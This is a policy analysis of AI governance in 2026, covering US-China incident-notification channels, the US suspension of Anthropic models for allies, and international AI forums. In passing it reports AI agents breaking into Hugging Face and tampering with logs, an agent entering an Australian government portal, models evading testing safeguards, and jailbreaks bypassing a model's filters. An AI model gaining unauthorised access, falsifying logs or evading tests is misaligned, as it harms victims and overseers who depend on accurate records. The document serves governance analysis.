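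If the victim had been a hospital network in Shanghai, China would have faced a large, concealed attack from American machines for a week before anyone in the United States could explain it. Washington could not have sent a warning because it would not have known about the attack. Beijing would have had to ask, and Washington would have had to answer honestly that it did not yet know. A channel that carries only alerts from the country whose model caused the problem would fail in the case where a misunderstanding is most likely, so it should also carry questions.

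The choice of threshold would also have affected which incidents were reported. Triolo suggests notifying the other country when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. The attack on Hugging Face would qualify, although the victim and the developer were both American, while the intrusion in Australia would not. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion into a foreign portal could meet that test, but a break-in that did little damage might not, even if it revealed that a model could escape its controls. His colleague Melanie Sisson separates accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks using AI, and wants both leaders told quickly about anything that involves nuclear command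 systems.

Triolo's threshold seems better for learning about dangerous models, because it can be met before any damage occurs. It would also produce many more messages, and many of them would reveal to a rival what a company's newest system can do, which is a real drawback for both governments. Triolo thinks the channel's survival through a period of tension would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

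Believing the message may be even harder, because a government that had attacked deliberately would also say that its model did it by accident. Logs could support the claim, but the Hugging Face agents had tampered with logs, and a full technical record would show the recipient how the agents got in. Sometimes the other government doesn't take the call. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

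### Three older channels

The hotline between Washington and Moscow began as a teleprinter, not a telephone. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between the two capitals took hours to arrive, and in June 1963 the two governments agreed on a direct link for emergencies. They did not define an emergency, so each leader could decide when to write. Lyndon Johnson and Alexei Kosygin exchanged about twenty messages during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. In one, Johnson explained that American aircraft were flying to help the USS *Liberty*, which Israeli forces had attacked, so that Moscow would not mistake the flight for an intervention in the war. Leaders used the link again in later crises, including the Arab-Israeli war of 1973.

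The comparison some officials and journalists have made between the AI channel and the hotline slightly overstates how useful the AI channel would be. Johnson could explain the flight because he knew why the aircraft had taken off, but a president asked about a swarm of agents may know less than the person asking.

The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 set rules of conduct for American and Soviet warships, which had been shadowing each other closely and had sometimes collided. The rules included a ban on simulating attacks by aiming weapons at the other side's ships. Each navy had to inform the other, through naval attachés, about collisions, damage and other incidents between their ships and aircraft. Officers from both sides met every year to review complaints. The two navies used the arrangement routinely, even when relations were bad in the early 1980s.

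After the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, workers at a Swedish power station detected radiation before Moscow had announced anything. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that September. It applies when an accident releases, or may release, radioactive material across a border in a way that could affect another state's safety. The notifying state must report the accident's nature, time and place "forthwith" to the International Atomic Energy Agency and, directly or through the agency, to the countries that may be affected.

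Its record is mixed. Japan began reporting to the agency on the first day of the Fukushima accident in 2011. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe measured radioactive ruthenium, but no government admitted to a release. Later scientific work pointed to the Mayak nuclear complex in Russia. The concentrations were too low to endanger Europeans, so a state could argue that it had no duty to report. Because the duty depends on harm abroad, a government can stay silent about an accident that others would have liked to learn from.

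The 1986 convention is the closest model for the message, because it defines when a country must send one and what it must report. But a neighbour can measure radiation and trace it to its source, which is much harder with a cyberattack routed through several countries. I would put more weight on the 1972 agreement's practice of annual meetings. If American and Chinese technical staff met every year to discuss past incidents, including ones too small for an alert, they would learn what the other side regards as normal before they had to interpret a message in a crisis. Triolo suggests that such staff could work in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies.

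### Chips and copied models

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Until then, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could often train its model on the same chip in a third country. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the change, and the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. China could, for example, bring back its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, since the ban was suspended only until later in November. The wider trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

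Nvidia's H200 remains the most advanced chip that Chinese customers can buy, and they need a licence to buy it. Bessent says they have ordered few because China is trying to build its own supply, though he thinks it is "probably many years behind". Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that more curbs will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency.

Bessent maintains that competition has "nothing to do" with the understanding on military AI. That may be true of the promise, which requires neither side to give up any chips. It is less convincing for the dialogue, because He and Bessent also lead the trade talks, and Bessent's department helped draft the latest curbs. If Beijing suspends the trade talks in protest, the officials meant to discuss runaway agents will stop meeting too.

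The other quarrel concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. American companies object when competitors use their models this way without permission, and OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had done so. Beijing rejects accusations of theft. Intellectual property was expected to be one of the priorities at the September summit, according to Asia Times, but it appears in neither government's list of results. The dispute affects safety as well as money, since a copy may acquire much of the original's ability without its safeguards. It also makes American companies warier of sharing detailed records of their models' behavior, which a useful incident report might contain.

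### What each government says about global rules

VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and he says he will not permit rules that destroy its potential. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. Trump objects to foreign authority over American companies and to anything that would make them lose their lead. He does see some risk in AI itself. In Shenzhen he called it "almost completely good" but added that it had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it".

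He was blunter after Xi's visit in September. CBS News reported that he told reporters the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that, since it led by at least a year, perhaps two, he was "not looking to open it up". If the lead is that long, sharing seems to help China for little in return. If it is four to eight months, as the AI Futures Project estimates, the United States has less to protect, but also less time to recover from a mistake.

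China wants the United Nations to have the central role. But its foreign ministry called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for global governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. At the White House, Xi said the two countries compete in AI but have even more reason to cooperate, and should use their strengths rather than guard against each other, as Global Times' *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-US relationship into action* (2026) reported. The Communist Party's newspaper had warned in June against an "AI Iron Curtain", according to South China Morning Post's *World does not want AI Iron Curtain, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says*.

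These are sensible aims for the country in second place. Openness would help China's companies catch up, and at the UN China can count on sympathy from many developing countries that also lack access to the best models. But the aims include no offer of restraint. Beijing rejects a slowdown too, and its foreign ministry speaks of promoting AI's development while improving its governance.

Each public also hears that the other side needs the talks more. Trump presents China as being behind and likely to benefit from American openness, while Chinese state media and commentators say Washington asked for talks because it fears losing the race. A leader who has told his voters or party this will find it awkward to make the first concession.

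Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most the relationship allows. China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which he thinks complicates any talks on cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would settle for a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system. Agreeing on a definition of an incident and a list of people to call would not require Trump to accept a global regulator or Xi to accept second place. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

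## Disagreements between the United States and its allies

Most American allies are not trying to build the most powerful AI before the United States does. They use American models, which run largely on chips that American companies designed, and many share its concerns about China. An accord between the United States and its allies ought to be easier to reach than one between rivals. But the United States signed neither of the two appeals for common safety measures that friendly governments published between September and November 2026. In June 2026, it had also cut the same governments off from two of the best American models without notice.

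Friendly governments can fail to agree even when any agreement would benefit them all. Suppose the United States and Europe each value their own preferred common rules at 3, the other's preferred common rules at 2, and separate rules at 1. Game theorists call this situation the battle of the sexes. The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in 1991 that power usually decides such disputes, and the United States has more of it here. If separate rules are worth 2.5 rather than 1 to the United States, because its companies already sell their models worldwide, it will accept common rules only if they are the ones it prefers.

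Europe would gain even from an accord based on American rules, which it values at 2, compared with 1 for no accord. But part of what it wants in return is dependable access to American models. Suppose that Europe places a value of 0 on giving up its own rules and then losing access anyway. If q is the probability that access lasts, signing is worth 2q, so Europe should sign only when q is above 1/2. These values are illustrative, but they show how doubt about access can block an agreement on safety.

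### The suspension of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic opened Project Glasswing to European organisations, including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, *Access is Not Safety*). Members use Anthropic's models to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers exploit them. Anthropic did not offer the strongest of these models, Mythos 5, to the public because it was so good at finding flaws.

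On the same day, the White House published an executive order on voluntary previews, in which the US government sees the most capable models before any other partner. The government keeps the threshold for choosing those models secret, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI.

Anthropic released Fable 5, a less powerful model with stronger safeguards, to the public on 9 June. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend access to both models for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States". The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

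Lutnick issued the order as an export control. American export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States, which is probably how the order could apply to Anthropic's staff. He cited "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security, a phrase that also appears in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department had sent companies private letters before, for example to restrict Nvidia's chip sales to China in 2022. It did not publish this letter either, so Europeans had no official text to study or challenge.

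The government issued the order because researchers had shown that carefully written prompts, known as jailbreaks, could get past Fable 5's safeguards and might let people use it for cyberattacks. Anthropic thought the order went too far. Its own tests later found that every model it tried could produce the same exploit, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Anthropic has an interest in that result, but Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey also consider the government's reason overstated. If they are right, the order took a tool away from defenders without preventing attackers from getting the same help elsewhere.

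Within a week, more than 100 senior cybersecurity experts from the United States and allied countries asked the government to lift the restrictions. Mythos 5 became available again on 30 June, after 18 days, to a small group of approved US government bodies and Glasswing participants. Fable 5 returned a day later, after Anthropic added filters to block the jailbreak.

The government intervened again that summer. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials examined the model's capabilities. Allies then had less reason to think that the Anthropic order was the product of one company's bad relations with the White House.

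### How Europe responded

French President Emmanuel Macron was hosting the G7 summit in Évian three days after the order. He called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but described their reaction as "strictly nationalist", according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). He promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. He also argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment.

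Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reported that the leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give chosen countries or companies access to the restricted models. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen was milder than Macron, saying that European use of the best models served both sides and praising American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly. A trusted-partners scheme would have restored access sooner for its members, but Washington could still have removed them.

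Many Europeans concluded that they needed more AI sovereignty, meaning the ability to build or run important systems without another country's permission. The French AI and Digital Council, a government advisory body, called the suspension a wake-up call in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) and urged European states to prioritize control over their digital dependencies. In Britain, BAE Systems, Babcock, Thales UK and other companies said they would design a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". France's domestic intelligence agency said in June that it would replace the American data company Palantir with a French supplier.

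Not all of this was a response to Lutnick's letter. The European Commission had unveiled its technology-sovereignty measures before the suspension. American tariffs had already made Europeans nervous in 2025, and Microsoft responded by promising to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend cloud services in Europe. A lawsuit would have been little use in June, because the suspension lasted less than three weeks. The German Marshall Fund considers full technology sovereignty unachievable and expects European governments to move national-security data to their own systems while businesses keep using American ones.

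Countries can also turn to open-weight models, which no foreign government can switch off once they have been downloaded. Many of the best are Chinese. Singapore's national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does. RUSI warns that American restrictions will strengthen China's appeal in developing countries. The restrictions could also make an accord harder to enforce by encouraging countries to use models that nobody can withdraw.

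### The September call and Carney's proposal

On 21 September 2026 Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They wrote that AI systems had recently evaded testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The call contains three demands:

- **Companies** should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for qualified independent evaluators to assess the risks.
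- **Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and give countries in every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- **UN members** should build on existing mechanisms and explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

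The first 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). Eleven of the countries are European: Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Germany, the Netherlands, Ireland, Spain and Moldova. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, Italy and Poland did not sign.

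Those absences weaken the first demand, because only a government can make testing mandatory and most of the companies concerned are under US or Chinese jurisdiction. The signatories could require tests for models sold in their own markets, but a company might sell its model elsewhere instead. The signatories also left the capability thresholds undefined and did not ask anyone to slow down.

Stubb personally wanted something like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN. He was willing to consider other arrangements so that governments would not reject the idea merely because the UN was involved, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman"*. Støre hoped that the G7 and Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 would take it up, because those groups are smaller and more focused. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence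 Wong, gave as his reason for signing that the risks cross borders, so safeguards need international cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil-rights group, objected that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on as before. Cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that he wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing European law and laws against hacking, with prison sentences for executives and fines in the billions. Governments could do this while they negotiate. But Spielkamp's plan, like the call, depends on American cooperation, since European authorities would have trouble imprisoning an executive in California without it.

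Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney has proposed a global body for "technological stability" to help set rules and limits. Støre says that when he asked Carney to join the September call, Carney agreed within ten minutes. Reporter.gr, a Greek news site, relayed both points from the Wall Street Journal, whose account does not specify the body's membership, budget or powers. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators and which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. A similar body would suit a networked accord, though it would probably achieve little without the United States and China.

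### The Paris Call

On 9 November Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, some of them by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call, whose signatories want advanced AI to be "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all" (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026). Given the events of June, the mention of availability is probably deliberate.

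ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that governments, developers and researchers promised a common framework for evaluating dangerous uses and loss of control, which would build on the work of the international network of AI safety institutes. They would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. They also promised better early warnings of serious incidents and agreed to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.

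Developers promised to disclose the capabilities, limits and known risks of their models, to let qualified outsiders evaluate them, and to build ways to shut them down. Governments plan to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and have promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses a border. The promise on liability could matter a great deal, because a company that might have to compensate foreign victims would have a reason to be careful even if no treaty bound its government.

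Seven companies signed the Paris Call, among them Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the appeal, which has no timetable or penalties, is too weak. A company could meet its publication duty while disclosing little if it decided for itself which results were sensitive.

Six states signed, according to the German news agency dpa's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*. France was the only one that had not already signed the September call.

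| Government | September call | Paris Call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway | Signed | Signed |
| France | Did not sign | Signed |
| Germany, 14 other countries and the European Commission | Signed | Not among first signatories |
| Britain, Japan, United States | Did not sign | Took part, did not sign |
| China | Did not sign | Not listed as a participant |

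So the second appeal added company promises but hardly widened the group of governments. The list of participants included no EU official, although the EU writes many of the rules that French and Dutch authorities apply. Bessent represented the United States. Libnanews reported that Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi supported more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the expertise of his country's AI Security Institute and said he would make AI a priority of Britain's G20 presidency. Japan and Britain apparently prefer cooperation between experts to a common rulebook.

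### Building a model together

Smaller powers could also pool their resources to build their own frontier models. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI pioneer, and his co-authors argued for this in the blueprint for "bridge powers" in November 2025. They warned that countries without their own models or the hardware to train them must choose between dependence and weakness, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025). A country that adopts foreign systems can lose access to them overnight, and one that avoids them may fall behind economically and militarily.

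Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, who contributed to a memo on the same idea, add a safety argument. Access to Mythos 5 lets Europeans use the model but gives them no say in how Anthropic trained it. Members of a partnership could decide which behaviour to reward in training and how fast to proceed. They could start as a small group and share costs, access and decisions. Sweden, for example, could contribute low-carbon electricity and researchers, and others could bring more chips or specialised data.

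Computing power is the main obstacle. Europe has about a tenth as much operational AI compute as the United States, and Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey expect a large gap to remain through 2030. Even if Europe pooled all its chips, it would probably have only about half as much compute as the five largest American owners each have on average, based on figures from the UN panel and Epoch AI.

New methods of distributed training could make it possible to pool chips across countries. Developers normally put thousands of chips in one place because the chips must exchange results constantly. With the new methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before combining its changes with those from other sites, so slower connections between countries are good enough. No one has yet demonstrated the most attractive of these methods at the scale of the largest frontier models.

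A partnership would also add another competitor in the AI race. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a third equal team raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 67% when nobody knows any team's capability and both enmity and μ (the relative importance of capability) are 1. With half that enmity and the same μ, a third team raises the risk from zero to 33%.

However, a partnership with a tenth of America's compute would resemble the team that is far behind in Stafford and colleagues' model, rather than an equal team. The team that is far behind has no reason to cut corners on safety, so the partnership should add little danger at first, but more if it succeeds in catching up. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey concede that such a partnership would not favour safety by default. Before spending billions on catching up, its members would need to agree on when they would stop.

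European leaders disagree about whether to join the AI race. Finnish Foreign Minister Elina Valtonen argued in *AI and a Case for European Confidence* that Europe needs secure computing power for the same reason that Finland keeps emergency supplies, and said this had "nothing to do with the race for frontier AI". But on 2 December Macron said that Europe could win the race and wanted to. He spoke after he and Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten gathered eight European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mistral AI and Siemens, which promised joint AI projects, according to Enikos.gr's *Μακρόν και Γέτεν κινητοποιούν οκτώ βιομηχανικούς κολοσσούς* (2026). The French presidency estimates that the projects could add up to €150 billion a year to the European economy in 2030–2035. Most of the eight companies make industrial products or business software, so the projects are still far from a shared frontier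 laboratory.

If such a partnership succeeded, its members could bargain with Washington as producers and would be less afraid of an American threat to cut off access. But an accord would then need the partnership's consent too.

### The American case against common rules

The June order shows that American officials see risks in frontier AI, but they object to sharing control of it. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN in September 2026 that the speed of frontier AI development was no reason to stop it or constrain it with new structures of global governance. Vice President JD Vance warned in 2025 that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry just as it was taking off, according to a column in Deccan Herald.

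Part of this case is sound. International rules change slowly, and a test that dozens of governments took two years to negotiate might miss the dangers of the models on sale by then. If China ignored the rules, they would slow only the companies the allies depend on. The countries that press hardest for global safeguards mostly use AI and do not host the leading developers, so they would lose little if development slowed. But they bear some of the risk, as Australia did when an OpenAI agent entered one of its government portals in June.

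The claim that rules would stifle a young industry is weaker. The Deccan Herald columnist pointed out that American companies already lead the world, and called the 2025 Paris summit declaration, which Vance was resisting, vague and hardly onerous. Britain also refused to sign, but partly because the declaration did too little to address national security, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*.

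American companies also disagree among themselves. At the UN in September, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both asked for a global standards body. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had suggested an American body modelled on FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms under government supervision. Developers would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the arrangement could become a starting point for international standards. Some Trump administration officials liked the idea. It stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk told the president they opposed it, according to Reporter.gr. Commercial interests therefore influence the American position, which could change if more executives decided that common rules would help them.

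### Whether European rules cause the split

Some critics blame the allies' laws for the divergence, arguing that Europe created it and could remove it by regulating less. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, including powers to demand information from developers and evaluate their models, while Congress had passed no comparable law by the autumn of 2026. There is some support for the critics' view from a European developer, Mistral AI, which complains in a white paper that overlapping rules create "legal quagmires" and that fragmented markets hinder growth.

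Mistral would benefit from lighter rules, and its complaints include routine matters such as company shares and the trips its chief executive must make for basic paperwork. The complaints are good evidence that doing business in Europe is difficult, but much weaker evidence that Europe's safety rules keep Washington out of an accord. The quarrel of June 2026 did not begin with a European law, and repealing the AI Act would not have kept Fable 5 running in Paris. The United States also controls models, and RUSI contrasts the EU's published legal powers with an American system that relies on a secret threshold, so companies and allies cannot tell in advance what Washington will require.

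The German Marshall Fund proposes a transatlantic working group where governments could settle disputes over AI export controls before they escalate. The group could start from a mutual recognition agreement on cybersecurity that the United States and the EU have committed to pursue. Existing export-control groups are a poor substitute because they have many members, decide by consensus and update their control lists slowly. The Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea would have some leverage in the group as suppliers to the chip industry.

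Such a group could begin with an American promise to warn allies before withdrawing a model and to keep hospitals, power grids and cyber defenders connected while they find a replacement. This would be a smaller step than a common safety rule, and Washington could make an exception for real emergencies. The promise would raise q in the earlier example, and Europe could risk more in an agreement with a government that had shown it would give notice.

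## International forums that already deal with AI

Governments that wanted to negotiate common rules could build on forums where they already assess the science of AI, agree on principles, bind themselves by treaty, collect reports from companies and discuss weapons. But no forum has yet produced a duty to test or restrain frontier models that both the United States and China accept.

| Job | Forum | Members | Legal force | Results so far | Great power missing |
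| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assess the science | UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts; all UN members | None | Preliminary report | None, but the US opposed the panel |
| Set principles | OECD AI Principles | 48 countries and the EU | None | Principles and a widely copied definition of AI | China, Russia |
| Set principles | AI summits | From 11 to about 90 signatories | None | Four declarations, company promises | Varies |
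| Set principles | World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding states | Founding treaty | Signed agreement | United States |
| Bind states | Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories | Binding once in force | One ratification | China, Russia |
| Collect company reports | G7 Hiroshima process | G7 and more than 50 supporting countries | None | Code and public reports | China, Russia |
| Restrain military use | Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | 128 states | Can adopt binding protocols | Two-year mandate on autonomous weapons | None |
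| Restrain military use | Responsible AI in the Military Domain | 35 signatories of the latest text | None | Three texts | United States, China, Russia |

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI and an annual Global Dialogue where governments can discuss what to do about it. Both deal only with non-military AI. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. When the Assembly appointed them in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

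The UN scientific panel on AI first met on 3 March and published a preliminary report on 1 July. It found that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous AI systems, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reported the panel's warning that clear evidence of a danger may arrive too late for governments to act. This is a problem for any accord whose obligations begin only after harm is proven. The panel's first full assessment is due in 2027, according to Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*.

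Four months is very fast for a UN report. Governments approve the main summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line, which takes years but makes it awkward for them to disown the findings later. They do not approve the AI panel's report. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such a body needs both scientific independence and political legitimacy. The AI panel seems to have more independence than legitimacy, at least in Washington.

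The first Global Dialogue was held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. In an interview carried by allAfrica before the meeting, the Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, said developing countries worried they might never catch up. The General Assembly had asked for a non-binding summary by the co-chairs and a second Dialogue in New York in 2027, but had not asked the meeting to negotiate rules. The panel's report is probably the more useful product of that July because negotiators elsewhere can cite it.

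### A treaty that is not yet in force

The Council of Europe's (2024) convention on AI was the first binding international treaty on the subject. Each party must take measures to identify and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Where appropriate, these must include testing before a system's first use and after significant changes. People must be able to complain if an AI system significantly affects their rights. Each party must give an independent body the power and resources to oversee compliance, and report to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining.

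This is close to a networked accord, with a central conference that can make recommendations but cannot punish anyone. It would do little about the most dangerous models, however, because of four limits on its scope:

- **Defence** is excluded completely.
- **National security** is exempt if a state wants it to be, although the state must still respect international law.
- **Research and development** on systems not yet available for use is excluded, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
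- **Private companies** are fully covered only when they act for public authorities. Otherwise each state must address the risks but can choose how.

The convention would probably not apply to a company that trained a model that can help design a pathogen and kept the model in its laboratory. If an intelligence agency then used the model, its government could rely on the national-security exemption. The convention would apply in full if a public hospital used the same model to read scans.

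*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) uses interviews to reconstruct how the negotiators arrived at these limits. The United States refused to accept duties on private companies because Congress had passed no law that would let the Biden administration impose them. Canada, Japan and Britain supported the US position. The European Commission wanted companies covered by default but gave way to get more signatures.

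On national security the positions were reversed, and each side ended up with the exemption that its domestic politics required. The Americans wanted national security covered, partly so that a government like China's could not join without accepting limits on its security services. The Commission could not agree because EU member states had kept national security out of their own AI Act and had given the Commission no mandate to negotiate on it.

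On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified the convention, on 15 May. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, and the EU is not a member. Once it has them, it takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If all the missing ratifications had arrived on 24 October, the earliest it could have entered into force was 1 February 2027.

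Governments have reasons not to hurry to ratify the convention. According to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), the lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls it "expressive hard law", a treaty in form that so far works mainly as a signal. A government gets credit for supporting AI regulation as soon as it signs. Ratification may require a vote in parliament and new laws, and it would activate the conference of the parties, which could gradually turn vague duties into specific expectations. The EU had less to fear because it plans to meet its duties on private companies through the AI Act.

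China and Russia have not signed the convention. They could join only after it entered into force, and only if every party entitled to vote on the invitation agreed. The convention might become the basis of an accord among democracies, but it is a poor starting point for an accord between rival states.

### Company reports and summit declarations

The G7 asked for much less in its Hiroshima code of conduct, published in October 2023. The code lists eleven actions for developers of advanced AI, including testing models before and after release, publishing their capabilities and limits, sharing information about incidents, and protecting model parameters from theft. Since February 2025 the OECD, an organisation made up mostly of rich democracies, has collected and published companies' accounts of how they follow the code. The first 20 organisations to report included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft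 and OpenAI.

The OECD does not check whether the reports are true, but all the companies answer the same questions, which makes it easier to notice when one avoids a subject. A national authority could later make the questionnaire compulsory and add penalties for false answers. The code sets no capability threshold, though, so a company can follow it without promising to hold back a model.

The AI summits have attracted more governments but have moved away from safety. At Bletchley in 2023, 28 countries and the EU agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul the following year, ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, also promised to define intolerable levels of risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those levels. The Chinese government did not sign the declaration.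 The companies' promise was probably the most demanding that any of the summits produced.

The Paris summit of February 2025 focused on inclusion and sustainability. About 60 governments and organisations signed its statement, including China but not the United States or Britain. The New Delhi summit of February 2026 produced a voluntary declaration, mainly about sharing the benefits of AI. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed it, including the United States and China. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

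### China's new organisation

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to the news site Arab48. The organisation will be based in Shanghai.

The agreement commits the organisation to AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which mentions no duty to test models or report incidents. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi presented the organisation as a response to the Global South's call, and that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called it a "natural development" of China's earlier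 proposals.

It does offer developing countries a founding seat, which they did not have in the G7 or the OECD. This could matter more to many of them than the absence of strict rules. The organisation cannot bind American companies, and most of its founders have no frontier developers, so its main use for an accord on frontier models might be to help China explain common rules to its partners.

### Autonomous weapons and other military AI

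The oldest of these forums is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons of 1980. Its protocols restrict or ban weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. For more than ten years its parties have discussed weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human approval. Not all of these weapons use AI (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

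The parties held a review conference in Geneva from 16 November 2026. A group of government experts had already reached consensus on elements of a possible agreement but left open whether it should be legally binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding text. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so a single objection was enough to defeat the proposal.

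Diplomats told reporters that Russian objections to procedure had led to the cancellation of some formal sessions, according to the Greek site InfoCom. The talks ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November with a compromise that gives the experts two years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to a binding treaty was still open. Weapons with autonomous capabilities are already causing concern in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, according to Khaama Press.

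Some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for a process outside the convention. Governments frustrated by slow talks have gone outside it before, writing separate treaties on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. But the United States, Russia and China joined neither, and since 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the mine treaty because they fear Russia. A separate treaty can be much stricter, but its members may find it hard to keep their commitments when a dangerous neighbour has not joined.

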